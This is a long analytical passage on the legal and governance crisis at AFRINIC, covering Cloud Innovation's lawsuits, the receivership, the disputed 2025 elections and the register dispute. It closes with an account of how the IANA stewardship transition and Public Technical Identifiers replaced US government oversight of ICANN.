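The court froze AFRINIC's money on 23 July. AFRINIC's list of court cases, Cloud Innovation's own statement and *AFRINIC Case Update* (Holen, 2021), a presentation by the head of RIPE NCC, all give this date. The Internet Governance Project's account gives 13 July at the start and 23 July further down. The court had granted the injunction on membership on 13 July, and the two orders are easy to confuse.

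AFRINIC applied on 26 July to vary the freeze so that it could pay essential costs, but the court set that application aside on 13 August. AFRINIC applied again on 19 August to have the freeze lifted or reduced. On 15 October the court declared the freeze void because Cloud Innovation had not given its attorney the power to start attachment proceedings. AFRINIC told its members that it had won, in a notice that Tinka (2021) forwarded in *Update on legal case*. By then, the company's defective application had cut AFRINIC off from its money for 84 days. The ruling did not affect the claim for damages.

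Cloud Innovation had meanwhile asked the court for authority to seize all 6.9 million unused addresses in AFRINIC's stock, but failed on 7 September. In October it sought a smaller freeze of $10 million that would have let AFRINIC withdraw $100,000 a month, less than a third of its average monthly spending. The court set that application aside too. The company appealed against the 15 October ruling but withdrew the appeal in February 2023.

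### Paying the staff, and the stability fund

AFRINIC had money during the freeze but could not spend it. According to its finance update for the third quarter of 2021, it held about US$10.9 million at the end of September, including a strategic reserve of US$6.3 million. Members could still pay their fees into its accounts.

The order arrived just after payday, when only three employees had yet to receive their July salaries. AFRINIC relied on outside help for the following months. Af-IX, an association of African internet exchange points, launched an appeal with industry groups in Kenya, Tanzania, Angola and Nigeria to keep AFRINIC running for three months. The Kenyan group, TESPOK, collected the donations and was to pay AFRINIC's bills directly so that the money would not enter the frozen accounts. ICANN also contributed through OTAM, an association of Mauritian outsourcing and telecoms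 firms, according to a letter from ICANN's chief executive to the Mauritian government (Marby, 2021).

AFRINIC (2026) explained the arrangement years later in answers to members' questions about its 2021 accounts. OTAM had acted as a management company and paid suppliers, while some funds went to a firm called Uniconsult for salaries. The accounts listed about half a million dollars from other organisations as payable, so AFRINIC formally owed the money. It would have covered roughly six weeks of AFRINIC's usual spending.

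The registries had created a stability fund in 2015 for emergencies of this kind. It consists of pledges, and no registry has to set money aside until it is needed. The NRO's *Joint RIR Stability Fund* lists pledges of about $2.65 million as of October 2022, including $100,000 from AFRINIC. To draw on them, a troubled registry's board must make a formal request, and the NRO's executive council must approve it unanimously. The money generally covers only registry work and support for policy-making. Af-IX gave that restriction as a reason for its own appeal, because AFRINIC also employed people who did other jobs.

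The fund paid out nothing. Kayihura had said that AFRINIC would use it only if the court refused to vary the freeze. The court refused on 13 August, and six days later RIPE NCC's board resolved unanimously to support AFRINIC if it asked, as Holen reported at the time. By 23 November, more than a month after the freeze ended, AFRINIC had still not asked. Donations were perhaps quicker and came with fewer conditions. Cash from the fund would also have had to reach AFRINIC without going through the banks, though the rules allow help in kind, such as lending staff.

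The other registries set limits on their help. Smith (2021), APNIC's communications director, told its members that no registry was responsible for another's debts and that none could unilaterally take over another's work. A more serious weakness is that the fund's published rules provide only for a registry's board to request help. This worked in 2021 because AFRINIC still had a board, but from 2022 it had no board able to make valid decisions.

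### Repeated injunctions and abuse of process

AFRINIC's undertaking of July 2021 was meant to last until the courts decided Cloud Innovation's appeal against the ruling of 7 July. AFRINIC's counsel withdrew it on 25 November, arguing that the company had failed to secure an early hearing. Two applications to hold AFRINIC to the undertaking failed. On 1 December AFRINIC wrote that the company's "temporary services" would end by 31 December at the latest. Two days later Cloud Innovation obtained a new injunction without AFRINIC being present. It had also gone to court in Seychelles, where the Supreme Court, in *Ex Parte* (2021), granted an injunction against AFRINIC on 12 November, again on the company's application alone, which lasted until October 2022.

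Cloud Innovation's appeal reached two judges in Mauritius in January 2022, and they set it aside with costs on 14 February (*Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd*, 2022 SCJ 51). In the court's records they had found eight applications since March 2021, all seeking in effect the same remedy, and they wrote that the company seemed "bent on having multiple bites at the cherry". Its lawyers had not told them that it already had a wide injunction from December, which made the appeal pointless, and the judges held that pursuing it would be an abuse of the court's process. They also noted that, as far as they could tell, the company had not lodged a main case in which a court could settle the dispute.

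Kayihura (2022), in *Court Update*, correctly told members that AFRINIC had won. But the judges dismissed the appeal because Cloud Innovation was already protected, so AFRINIC still could not end the company's membership.

AFRINIC then tried to use the same principle against the December injunction. It argued that this was the ninth application for the same relief and that Cloud Innovation was switching between divisions of the court to find a friendlier judge. Judge Hamuth-Laulloo rejected the argument on 19 July 2022 in *Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd* (2022 SCJ 253). Under English cases that Mauritian courts follow, the test is whether circumstances have changed materially since the last application. She found that they had each time, usually because of AFRINIC's own actions, which were sending the March letter, terminating the membership, withdrawing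 its undertaking and announcing the December cut-off.

In one of these steps, a letter of 27 August 2021, AFRINIC cited evidence that more than two-thirds of 632 active sites on Cloud Innovation's addresses involved illegal gambling, pirated films or pornography. Cloud Innovation did not reply, and asked the court to order AFRINIC to disclose the evidence and not to act on the accusation.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeal judges ended an appeal that no longer had a purpose, whereas Hamuth-Laulloo had to decide whether to shut out a claim that no court had heard on its merits. She was also unimpressed by AFRINIC's conduct. The company's counsel argued that AFRINIC kept raising procedural objections to avoid a trial, and the argument has some merit. AFRINIC won in July and October 2021 because of questions about an attorney's or a witness's authority, and neither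 win brought a decision on the contract any closer.

Her approach is fair to a member with a real grievance, but it puts a registry in a difficult position. Each step a registry takes to enforce its rules, such as sending a notice, setting a deadline or terminating a contract, can justify another application. Only three of Cloud Innovation's eight applications produced an interim order, but those orders and AFRINIC's undertaking protected the company in Mauritius from 29 March to the end of 2021, except for two gaps totalling about two weeks.

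### Why suing paid

The sums at stake explain why Cloud Innovation could afford to lose so many applications.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the company's addresses at the 2021 price of $30 each | $189 million |
| Yearly income from leasing all of them at $2 each | $12.6 million |
| AFRINIC's membership fees, 2021 | $6.0 million |
| AFRINIC's total expenses, 2021 | $4.1 million |
| AFRINIC's legal fees, 2021 | $0.63 million |
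| Cloud Innovation's yearly fee to AFRINIC | about $0.01 million |

The fee income and expenses come from AFRINIC's *Annual Report 2021*, and the legal fees from its audited accounts. AFRINIC had budgeted $148,630 for legal and consulting fees that year, but its legal fees alone were more than four times that.

A lawsuit is worth bringing if its chance of success, multiplied by what it would save, exceeds its cost. Nobody has published Cloud Innovation's legal costs. If they equalled AFRINIC's, a suit that would save addresses worth $189 million was worth bringing at any chance of success above 0.34%. If they were ten times AFRINIC's, the threshold would still be only 3.4%.

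The $189 million is theoretical, because the company could not easily have sold its blocks outside the region. Lease income is a more realistic measure, and it makes delay valuable even to a company that expects to lose. At $2 per address, 18 days of lease income would have matched AFRINIC's legal bill for all of 2021. Leasing only half its addresses would have earned the company more in a year than AFRINIC collected from all its members. The company still held the blocks in October 2026, more than five years after AFRINIC's deadline.

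AFRINIC had almost nothing to gain financially from winning. It would have lost one member's fee and recovered addresses that it could issue only for modest fees. The benefit would have gone to the African networks that later received those addresses. AFRINIC issued 282,624 IPv4 addresses in 2021, and at that rate the disputed blocks would have lasted 22 years. But AFRINIC's existing members were paying for the lawyers through their fees.

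Losing carried some risk for Cloud Innovation. The courts ordered it to pay costs several times, and the failed freeze exposed it to a claim for damages, although AFRINIC's list of cases up to October 2025 includes no such claim. According to the Internet Governance Project, some network operators also discussed refusing to carry its addresses, which would have hurt the company far more than a costs order. Five years later, IPinfo still detected hundreds of thousands of the addresses in use.

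## AFRINIC without a board: receivership and disputed elections

The freeze on AFRINIC's money ended in October 2021, and the next year AFRINIC lost its board. Under its constitution, members elect eight directors for three-year terms, and the chief executive is the ninth. At least five must take part for a decision to be valid. In May and June 2022, three companies obtained interim injunctions from the Supreme Court of Mauritius that left too few directors able to act.

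| Date | Applicant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2022 | Larus Cloud Service | AFRINIC could not hold its election of directors |
| 14 June 2022 | Africa on Cloud | The board could not meet with one director, Abdalla Omari, present, or consider extending elected directors' terms |
| 30 June 2022 | Crystal Web | The chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, could not act as a director until members had elected a new board |

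Larus Cloud Service shares a name with LARUS, a company owned by Lu Heng, who also owns Cloud Innovation. Africa on Cloud had petitioned for AFRINIC's liquidation the previous November, according to AFRINIC's list of court cases.

An interim injunction is meant to keep things as they are until a court decides the dispute, but a board with fixed terms shrinks if elections are blocked. The first injunction stopped members from filling seats, and the other two kept Omari and Kayihura out of board meetings. By November 2022 three directors remained. Kayihura's time as chief executive ended on 4 November, and there was no valid board to appoint a successor.

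### The request for court-appointed directors

Under section 136 of the Companies Act, a Mauritian court can appoint a company's directors. Four applicants asked for this in 2022, among them Kayihura and Crystal Web, the company that had obtained the injunction against him. Another applicant, Benjamin Eshun, a director since September 2020, asked the court to appoint any three of five candidates whom AFRINIC's nomination committee had already approved, to serve until the 2023 members' meeting. AFRINIC supported his application. The appointments would have given the board six directors, one more than it needed.

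The judge refused on 14 February 2023, in *Benjamin Adzenyamebeye Eshun v African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd* (2023). Eshun had explained that AFRINIC could not approve its 2023 budget or meet its financial commitments. But the judge thought it "presumptuous" to call this a complete deadlock, because other members might claim a say in who the directors were and the court had yet to decide the injunction cases. AFRINIC had also adopted its 2021 accounts at a members' meeting despite the first injunction, and the law allowed it to call a special meeting.

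The point about meetings is weak, since a special meeting could not have elected anyone while the Larus injunction stood. The concern about other members is more serious, because three directors from a list that AFRINIC favoured would have helped decide how it fought the members who had gone to court. The judge urged both sides to get the injunction cases heard quickly, but the court did not set aside the Larus application until 12 September 2023, nearly 16 months after granting the injunction. On the same day, another judge put AFRINIC into receivership.

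### How AFRINIC lost its right to be heard

Cloud Innovation had asked for a receiver on 7 March 2023, three weeks after the court turned Eshun down. It wanted the receiver to preserve AFRINIC's assets and the value of its business until the court decided the main lawsuit, which Cloud Innovation had filed in April 2022. Receivers often recover money for a lender, but AFRINIC's problem was not debt. Cloud Innovation also wanted the court to bar AFRINIC from relocating, merging or restructuring.

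AFRINIC raised three objections. It wanted Cloud Innovation, as a foreign company, to deposit $100,000 towards legal costs. It denied that the company was a member with the right to bring the case. It also argued that Cloud Innovation was abusing the court's process by complaining about a situation it had caused.

AFRINIC's lawyers never finished making these arguments. On 11 September, Cloud Innovation's barrister challenged their authority to appear. They produced a board resolution from August 2021, but the judge held that they could not rely on it when AFRINIC had neither a board with a quorum nor a chief executive, and she excluded them. The next day Arthur Carindal N'Guessan, a senior manager at AFRINIC, offered to speak for the staff, and she refused him too because no board had authorised him. She then heard only Cloud Innovation's side and ruled the same day.

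Her order appointed the Official Receiver and gave him six months to hold a board election and have a chief executive appointed. It also imposed the restrictions on moving and restructuring. Cloud Innovation had asked for these measures only until its main lawsuit ended, but the judge did not include that limit.

Eshun filed an appeal in AFRINIC's name on 28 September 2023, with a deposit of 25,000 rupees, or roughly $500. Under Mauritian law the appeal automatically suspended the order, so the receiver lost his powers after 16 days. According to AFRINIC and its later receiver, people whose terms had expired ran the company from then until October 2024.

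### Why the appeal failed

The judges set the appeal aside on 15 October 2024, in *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024). They did not decide whether AFRINIC should be in receivership, because they found that nobody had the authority to bring the appeal.

The judges first considered whether Eshun was still a director. The constitution gave him three years, ending on the date of the annual members' meeting held around the third anniversary of his appointment. AFRINIC argued that he stayed in office until that meeting took place. The judges thought this would let a director remain indefinitely if nobody called a meeting. They followed an English case about the Sherlock Holmes International Society, in which a director's term ended on the last day the meeting could lawfully have taken place. The Companies Act allows at most 15 months between annual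 meetings. AFRINIC's last one was in June 2022, so Eshun's term ran out in September 2023, before he lodged the appeal.

AFRINIC also relied on cases in which a company's board keeps some powers during receivership, including the power to contest the receiver's appointment. The judges accepted the principle but held that only a board with a quorum has that power. AFRINIC had at most four directors (the 2023 judgment had counted three), which was too few for a quorum. Even if Eshun had still been in office, he could not have acted alone.

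The lawyers' authority failed for a related reason. The August 2021 resolution had named them as AFRINIC's legal team against Cloud Innovation, but it left it to Kayihura to instruct lawyers in future cases. Once he was gone, nobody could do so.

Each of these steps makes sense as company law, but together they meant that the lack of a quorum both justified the receivership and prevented AFRINIC from contesting it. The judges made no order for costs, called rebuilding the board a matter of "utmost urgency", and gave the Official Receiver two months to complete it.

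The first receiver, Vasoodayven Virasami, missed that deadline. A court application led to his removal, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). His successor, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over on 12 February 2025 and organised an election for June.

### The dispute over nominations

Under AFRINIC's constitution, a nomination committee finds and vets candidates and supervises the vote. Dabee appointed an English barrister, Simon Davenport KC, to chair it, and Davenport chose the other members after advertising the posts. AFRINIC said that Dabee could not pick members by region because every region's seat was up for election, and that he wanted a neutral panel.

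Critics doubted that the committee was neutral. In April 2025 the Mauritian Registrar of Companies had listed Cloud Innovation as a "registered member" of AFRINIC, a status that belongs to directors. Two people on the committee had earlier given an opinion supporting the company's registration. The Internet Governance Project reported fears that the committee had ties to Cloud Innovation and that the company could influence the new board.

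On 6 June ICANN published a statement questioning the election's fairness. The Tanzanian Internet Service Providers Association cited the statement when it obtained an interim injunction on 13 June to delay the vote, in a dispute over the voting rights of members who had joined since September 2023. ICANN itself went to court on 18 June, the day electronic voting opened. It wanted Dabee to state publicly that Cloud Innovation's registration gave it no special rights, publish an assessment of the harm to the election, replace the committee's chairperson, and reconstitute the committee.

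The court heard ICANN's application at ten the next morning and ruled at one. Judge Mary Jane Lau Yuk Poon found that ICANN had no standing (the legal right to bring a case). Dabee had already offered to publish a communiqué on Cloud Innovation's status, and the judge thought this would meet ICANN's other requests. She refused to replace the committee because voting had begun, Dabee had told her he had corrected Cloud Innovation's entry, and a company with over 2,000 members needed a board. She also dismissed the Tanzanian challenge.

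Both sides claimed to have won. ICANN's general counsel announced that it had obtained a ruling ordering the communiqué, while AFRINIC replied that this did not reflect what had happened in court. AFRINIC's account was more accurate, because Dabee had volunteered the communiqué and ICANN had lost on both standing and the committee. Although it is critical of Lu, the Internet Governance Project called ICANN's intervention a "lamentable over-reach". Oddly, Cloud Innovation, one of more than 2,000 customers, had been able to have AFRINIC put into receivership, while ICANN, which is responsible for the register from which AFRINIC draws its addresses, had no right to ask a court to correct the receiver.

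### Election day, 23 June 2025

The committee stayed in place, but the election failed. In-person voting took place on Monday 23 June. According to ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), from South Africa's association of internet providers, one party claimed to hold powers of attorney (documents authorising it to act for others) from nearly half of AFRINIC's resource members. At least some were apparently fraudulent. A member based in Mauritius came to vote in person and found someone already voting on its behalf with a power of attorney.

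Nearly half of AFRINIC's more than 2,000 members would be around 1,000 votes. The bylaws allow a person voting in person to hold at most five proxies, but Digital Business Africa (2025) reported that the 2025 election imposed no limit. Under the usual cap, casting those votes would have taken about 200 people. A forger might still have found that many helpers, but it would have been much harder to do quietly.

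ISPA did not name the party. Before election day, the Internet Governance Project had alleged that the Number Resource Society, an advocacy group that Lu operates, had campaigned to sway and sometimes buy votes at AFRINIC and APNIC, but the project did not connect the group with forged documents.

Davenport suspended the election late on Monday, and several parties complained to the police. On Wednesday Dabee announced that the count had continued. That day ICANN wrote to him about the proxies and about candidates who had never received their electronic voting credentials, and warned of a compliance audit. ISPA and the Mauritian government also objected. By evening Dabee had annulled the election, and the court later gave him until 30 September to hold another.

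ICANN was right to be alarmed about the election, although its requests to the court concerned the nomination committee and would not have addressed powers of attorney. On 16 July, ICANN (2025) warned members that signing a power of attorney could give away more than their vote for directors. If few others took part, someone holding nearly half the membership's votes could come close to the 75% needed to amend AFRINIC's constitution or liquidate it.

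### The petition to liquidate and the government's inspector

In July Cloud Innovation petitioned the Supreme Court to liquidate AFRINIC. It argued that after the failed election, liquidation was the only way to protect the networks that depend on AFRINIC. According to AFRINIC (2025), the company wanted a liquidator of its own choice.

ISPA feared that the process could endanger AFRINIC's stock of unissued addresses or tie it up in court, forcing African operators to lease from brokers instead. Cloud Innovation's business is leasing out addresses, so the company could benefit from this outcome even if the petition was sincere.

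The government responded on 18 July, when the Prime Minister, Navin Ramgoolam, designated AFRINIC a "declared company" under section 230 of the Companies Act. The designation required the Registrar of Companies to appoint an inspector. Woodcock (2025), in *AfriNIC news*, circulated the official notice, which described the process that led to the receivership as legally questionable, blamed two successive receivers for failing to hold an election in time, and cited the damage to Mauritius's reputation.

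The courts kept making orders about AFRINIC after the designation, and the winding-up case was still open in late 2026, although the designation was still in force some time after the September 2025 election. Initial accounts had described stronger effects. ISPA understood that the designation protected AFRINIC from liquidation during the investigation, and L'Express' unsigned legal analysis, *The AFRINIC case and the appointment of the inspector*, quoted a description of it as suspending existing court cases.

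On 25 July the President named a serving Supreme Court judge, N. F. Ohsan-Bellepeau, as the inspector and released the judge from other duties until the end of September. According to CircleID's *Mauritius Steps In* (2025), the judge was to investigate whether the court had appointed the receivers properly, how the receivers had behaved, and whether Cloud Innovation's attempts to change its membership status and liquidate AFRINIC involved criminal offences.

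The investigation lasted less than four weeks. A court halted it with an interim injunction, Ohsan-Bellepeau gave up the role on 18 August, and the Acting President then revoked the appointment. BTW Media, which Lu's company LARUS owns, reported that the legal challenge centred on the vagueness of the inspector's mandate. L'Express made a stronger objection. Under the constitution of Mauritius, the President appoints judges on the advice of a judicial commission, and L'Express argued that the President could not release a judge from judicial work without consulting it.

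Its point holds whatever one thinks of Cloud Innovation. The government asked a serving judge to investigate, on the executive's behalf, whether the courts had been right to put AFRINIC into receivership. An inquiry into possible misuse of the courts probably needed more independence from the government than this one had. The inquiry ended without public findings, so the questions about the receivers and Cloud Innovation remained open.

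### The rerun that seated a board

AFRINIC changed the voting rules before holding another election. It moved all voting online and abolished proxies and powers of attorney. Each member had to submit a form naming its voter. AFRINIC then notified all the contacts it had on file for that member, so that they could object, and checked for itself that the voter represented the member. It also published the full list of voters.

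These rules dealt with the problem of 23 June, when a member had to turn up in Mauritius to discover that somebody else was casting its vote. Under the new rules, a member could discover an impostor before voting began and without travelling. The method still depended on AFRINIC's contact records being correct, which its earlier audit had shown to be a weak point for older address holders.

AFRINIC told its members that a judge's order of 5 September had put the election under the supervision of Mauritius's Electoral Commissioner. The members elected a board that month, two years after the court had given a receiver six months to arrange an election. AFRINIC said turnout was unprecedentedly high. Cloud Innovation asked a court to declare the result invalid.

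For the 2026 elections, the board appointed a nomination committee of seven people who already held elected or community-chosen posts in AFRINIC's governance. This avoids having a receiver pick the committee, but makes the next board depend partly on people already inside the organisation.

### Which services kept running

AFRINIC's staff kept up the registry's existing records while it had no board. In October 2024 the NRO, the joint organisation of the regional registries, praised them for having "maintained operations" for members. The registry carries no traffic, so the crisis did not cut African users off from the internet.

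AFRINIC stopped issuing new addresses in November 2024, according to the Prime Minister's notice, soon after the appeal judges had restored the receivership. ITREALMS (2025) reported that AFRINIC had begun issuing IPv4 and IPv6 addresses again at about the time the government announced its investigation in July 2025, so the halt lasted about eight months. A shortage did not cause the halt, since AFRINIC still had hundreds of thousands of IPv4 addresses available at the end of 2025.

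AFRINIC also could not approve a budget or appoint a chief executive, and the Internet Governance Project listed policy-making among the activities that the lawsuits had blocked. Audits of past years' accounts were still under way after the new board took office. Policy work has since resumed. *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports on AFRINIC's 38th public policy meeting, held in the city that November.

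Cloud Innovation has again tried to stop the allocations, this time by applying for an injunction against issuing any new addresses. It argues that the receiver exceeded his authority when he approved new ones. The argument has some basis in the 2023 order, which required the receiver to preserve the "status quo" of AFRINIC's assets. But the same order required him to maintain the value of the business, and issuing addresses is a large part of a registry's business.

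### A board and a receiver at the same time

Electing a board did not end the receivership. Dabee applied to end it on 8 October 2025, as he and the board announced in a joint statement. According to an undated update from AFRINIC, Cloud Innovation objected to his discharge and there were calls for another receiver. The court heard his application and reserved its judgment. A year later he was still receiver, so both he and the board had authority over AFRINIC.

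The receiver's original mandate was to protect the assets, hold an election and see that a chief executive was appointed. Only the appointment remains incomplete. AFRINIC (2026) announced in August that the board, with the receiver's consent, had chosen Mike Silber, who will take office on 1 January 2027. By then AFRINIC will have gone more than four years without a permanent chief executive. Silber is a South African lawyer who manages regulatory affairs at the mobile operator MTN. He has sat on the boards of ICANN and ISPA, both of which objected to the June 2025 election. His board experience is useful, though Cloud Innovation may well cite it as evidence of bias.

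Critics have questioned Dabee's impartiality. In September 2025 he replied publicly to allegations that he was linked to Cloud Innovation, and acknowledged being a non-executive director of AAA Global Services, a management company. Emmanuel Vitus, in CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*, published in October 2026, thinks Dabee's background warrants precise explanations.

His conduct has not consistently favoured either side. In June 2025 he gave the court a written undertaking that led towards Cloud Innovation's entry in the company register, and he defended a nomination committee that the company's opponents distrusted. Since then he has issued addresses against the company's wishes and demanded its removal from the register, and the company has opposed his discharge. This does not settle whether he should have taken the job, because a receiver must appear independent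 as well as act fairly.

### The disputed entries in the register

In May 2021, Cloud Innovation petitioned to change AFRINIC's register and also demanded $1.8 billion in compensation. The dispute over the register became much more complicated after the courts began making orders about it in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The court makes an order on the petition, and the Registrar of Companies lists Cloud Innovation as a "registered member" |
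| 11 June 2025 | The court varies the order and directs AFRINIC and the Registrar to record the company as a member |
| 19 June 2025 | The judge in ICANN's case describes the company as simply a resource member |
| 13 May 2026 | An entry for the company appears in the register |
| 22 May 2026 | The entry has gone |
| 2 October 2026 | The company files a formal request to enforce the June 2025 order |
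| 9 October 2026 | A new entry begins |
| 29 October 2026 | The receiver demands its removal |

The May dates come from BTW Media (2026), which attributes them to certificates from the companies registry. BTW Media has a stake in the matter, but AFRINIC's own account of the October entry is broadly similar. On 9 May, shortly before the first of these entries appeared, AFRINIC (2026) argued that the June 2025 order did not concern its statutory register of registered members, and said it might ask the court to clarify which register the order meant.

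Lu answered in *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, published by CircleID in November 2026. He concedes that "registered member" was the wrong category and that the listing never gave his company a board seat, but he maintains that the wrong category does not cancel its membership. He also points out that his company used its rights as a member to obtain the receivership, which led to the election that put the present directors in office. In his view, the directors cannot rely on those rights for their own authority and then deny them when the company holds the directors to account.

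The wording of the June 2025 order favours Lu more than AFRINIC admits. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that the court directed AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation "as a member under Section 91 of the Companies Act" and told the Registrar of Companies to make matching entries. The Registrar does not keep AFRINIC's customer list, so it is hard to see how the order could concern only that list. The receiver had undertaken to correct AFRINIC's records within 15 days, but the company waited 11 months for an entry.

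AFRINIC's best reply is the later ruling of 19 June, which described Cloud Innovation as a resource member. But that ruling decided an application by ICANN about the election, and Cloud Innovation says the ruling addressed only the earlier, mistaken listing.

Lu's argument from the receivership is weaker. His company obtained the receivership as an "entitled person", a status that did not require an entry in the register. AFRINIC can therefore accept that the receivership was valid and still dispute the entry.

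His complaint about procedure is more convincing. If the June 2025 order is unclear, the court that made it can explain it, as AFRINIC suggested in May. Instead, the receiver sent his demand to the Registrar and copied it to the Prime Minister, the technology minister, the Attorney General and the State Law Office. AFRINIC has since said it will pursue legal and administrative remedies.

It is unclear how much the entry would add to Cloud Innovation's powers. Williams reports that the company cites the rights to vote on the accounts and the auditor, which resource members already have. The entry probably mattered most in April 2025, when no elected directors were left and an outsider might have been the only registered member. The directors elected that September are now registered members too, but Cloud Innovation is asking the court to invalidate their election. If the company won and kept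 its entry, AFRINIC could return to the position it was in that April.

### The winding-up case in 2026

On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court made two orders that went against Cloud Innovation. According to AFRINIC, the court issued the first, an interim order, after LARUS published a claim that the court had authorised the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. No court had authorised leasing, but that does not mean leasing breaches the contract, which is the question behind the original dispute.

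The other order allowed ICANN to become a party to the winding-up case that Cloud Innovation had started. In June 2025 ICANN had failed because it tried to start its own case under a law that did not give it that right. ICANN can now oppose the liquidation, but it did not gain a general right to take AFRINIC's receiver to court.

It had little success in its first reported argument. In November 2026, Vitus reported in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* that AFRINIC and ICANN had both opposed reviving the petition, but the court allowed it after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained an earlier absence. His sources, an unnamed Supreme Court judge and others close to the case, expected the petition to return to court in February 2027, though he found no published order setting the date. The new chief executive would then have been in office for only a month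 or two.

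## How the IANA transition replaced United States oversight

When AFRINIC lost its board, only a court could step in. ICANN, which is responsible for the registers above AFRINIC's, was overseen until 2016 by the United States government, which contracted it to perform the IANA functions and could hire another organization instead. Before the government gave up that power, the domain operators, engineers and lawyers who depended on ICANN spent two years designing a substitute. They considered how ICANN might go bankrupt, fall under one group's control or become unable to act.

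### The contract with the US government

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications. It had a contract with ICANN for the IANA functions and a separate agreement with Verisign, which runs .com, for maintaining the root zone. The root zone is the file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or South Africa's .za, and the servers that hold each domain's records. Computers rely on it to find names, so a domain that was missing from the file would gradually become unreachable.

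When ICANN wanted to change the root zone file, for instance to add a domain, it sent the change to NTIA. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own policies and passed the change to Verisign. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* found no record of NTIA ever refusing a change. A refusal would have affected a particular country or company and probably caused an international dispute, so the government could hardly use this power.

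The contract was a more practical check because it ran for a fixed term, and NTIA could choose another contractor without proving that ICANN had broken a rule. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled its tender because no bid met its requirements, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN had to bid again, and won the contract that July. No rival took over, but ICANN knew that it could lose the work.

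### Why NTIA left, and on what conditions

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", the mix of companies, engineers, user groups and governments that already took part in ICANN's policy-making. It presented this as the last step in a plan from 1998, when the Commerce Department committed to private leadership of the domain name system, and argued that ICANN had matured since then. Politics probably affected the timing, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 had made the US role harder to defend abroad. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the five regional registries and several internet standards bodies called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions.

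NTIA required the transition plan to have broad community support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of the IANA functions' customers and keep the internet open. NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation.

The last condition ruled out the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that some governments preferred. It also meant that no other government could hold the contract, so unless the planners created a new outside party, nobody would be able to dismiss ICANN the way NTIA could.

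NTIA asked ICANN to organise the planning, which was awkward because the plan had to constrain ICANN. Thirteen communities chose the 30 members of the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group, which did the work. The group asked IANA's three sets of customers for separate proposals and combined them in its *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA)* (2015).

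### Three sets of customers

| Function | Main customers | Arrangement after 2016 | Who checks performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocks | The five regional registries | Service agreement with ICANN | A review committee with members from each region |
| Protocol numbers | The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards | Existing memorandum with ICANN, plus yearly agreements | The IETF and its oversight bodies |
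| Domain names | Operators of top-level domains | Contract between ICANN and a new subsidiary | A customer committee and regular reviews |

The IETF and the registries submitted their plans in January 2015. They already had their own organisations and could sign agreements with ICANN or, if necessary, with a different operator. The registries also wanted somebody other than the operator to own the IANA trademarks and the iana.org domain name, and suggested the IETF Trust. This was sensible, because an operator that owned the name could make itself hard to replace.

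ICANN and the registries signed their service agreement on 29 June 2016. It lets the registries hold ICANN to agreed standards of service, but it gives ICANN no matching power over a registry. The transition therefore did not help ICANN intervene when AFRINIC's board collapsed six years later.

The domain operators took until June 2015 to finish their proposal. They had no common organisation outside ICANN that could sign a contract, and ICANN also makes the policies for many of their domains. Their first draft, in December 2014, proposed that an outside company, "Contract Co", take over NTIA's role of awarding the contract. After extensive comments, the drafters put forward four models, two outside ICANN and two inside, and eventually settled on a subsidiary of ICANN.

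### Public Technical Identifiers

The subsidiary is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a California non-profit that ICANN incorporated in August 2016. ICANN is its only member. The existing IANA staff, data and procedures moved to PTI. PTI's main contract covers domain names, but according to IANA, ICANN also subcontracts to PTI the work that ICANN has promised to the registries and the IETF.

Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN elects PTI's directors and must base PTI's fees on direct costs. The bylaws also bar PTI from subcontracting the naming work. ICANN cannot change the main terms of the contract if the councils of two of its constituent bodies both object. These are the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), which represents operators of national domains such as .za, and the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO),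 which brings together operators and sellers of domains such as .com with business and non-commercial users.

A Customer Standing Committee monitors PTI's performance. Under the 2023 bylaws, its core members are two representatives of generic domain operators and two of country domain operators, alongside a liaison from PTI. The committee can press PTI to fix a problem and can escalate the problem to the ccNSO and GNSO, but it cannot start a special review itself. ICANN's *Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 (Customer Standing Committee) and 18* (2026) describes changes to the committee's composition and the timing of reviews. The community approved the changes in July 2026, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026).

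A review team examines PTI's work on domain names at least every five years. Its 12 members come from across ICANN's constituent bodies, including governments and security specialists. The team can recommend changes to the contract or, in a serious case, begin the process of taking the work away from PTI.

### How PTI could lose the naming function

Separation after a special review would go as follows:

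1. The Customer Standing Committee's procedures fail to correct a problem at PTI.
2. The ccNSO and GNSO councils each vote by supermajority for a special review. (A regular five-yearly review can also recommend separation, which makes this step unnecessary.)
3. The review team recommends setting up a working group on separation. Both councils must approve by supermajority, and then ICANN's board must approve.
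4. The working group decides what to do. If it wants to invite bids from other operators, the councils and the board vote again.
5. The working group chooses a new operator, and the councils and the board vote for a third time.
6. ICANN signs a contract with the new operator and pays for the change. It may not raise domain operators' fees to cover the transition.

The process has eight supermajority votes by the councils and three votes by the board. The board needs a two-thirds majority to refuse a recommendation at steps 3 to 5, but it may refuse again after a public forum. The wider community can overturn each of the board's approvals.

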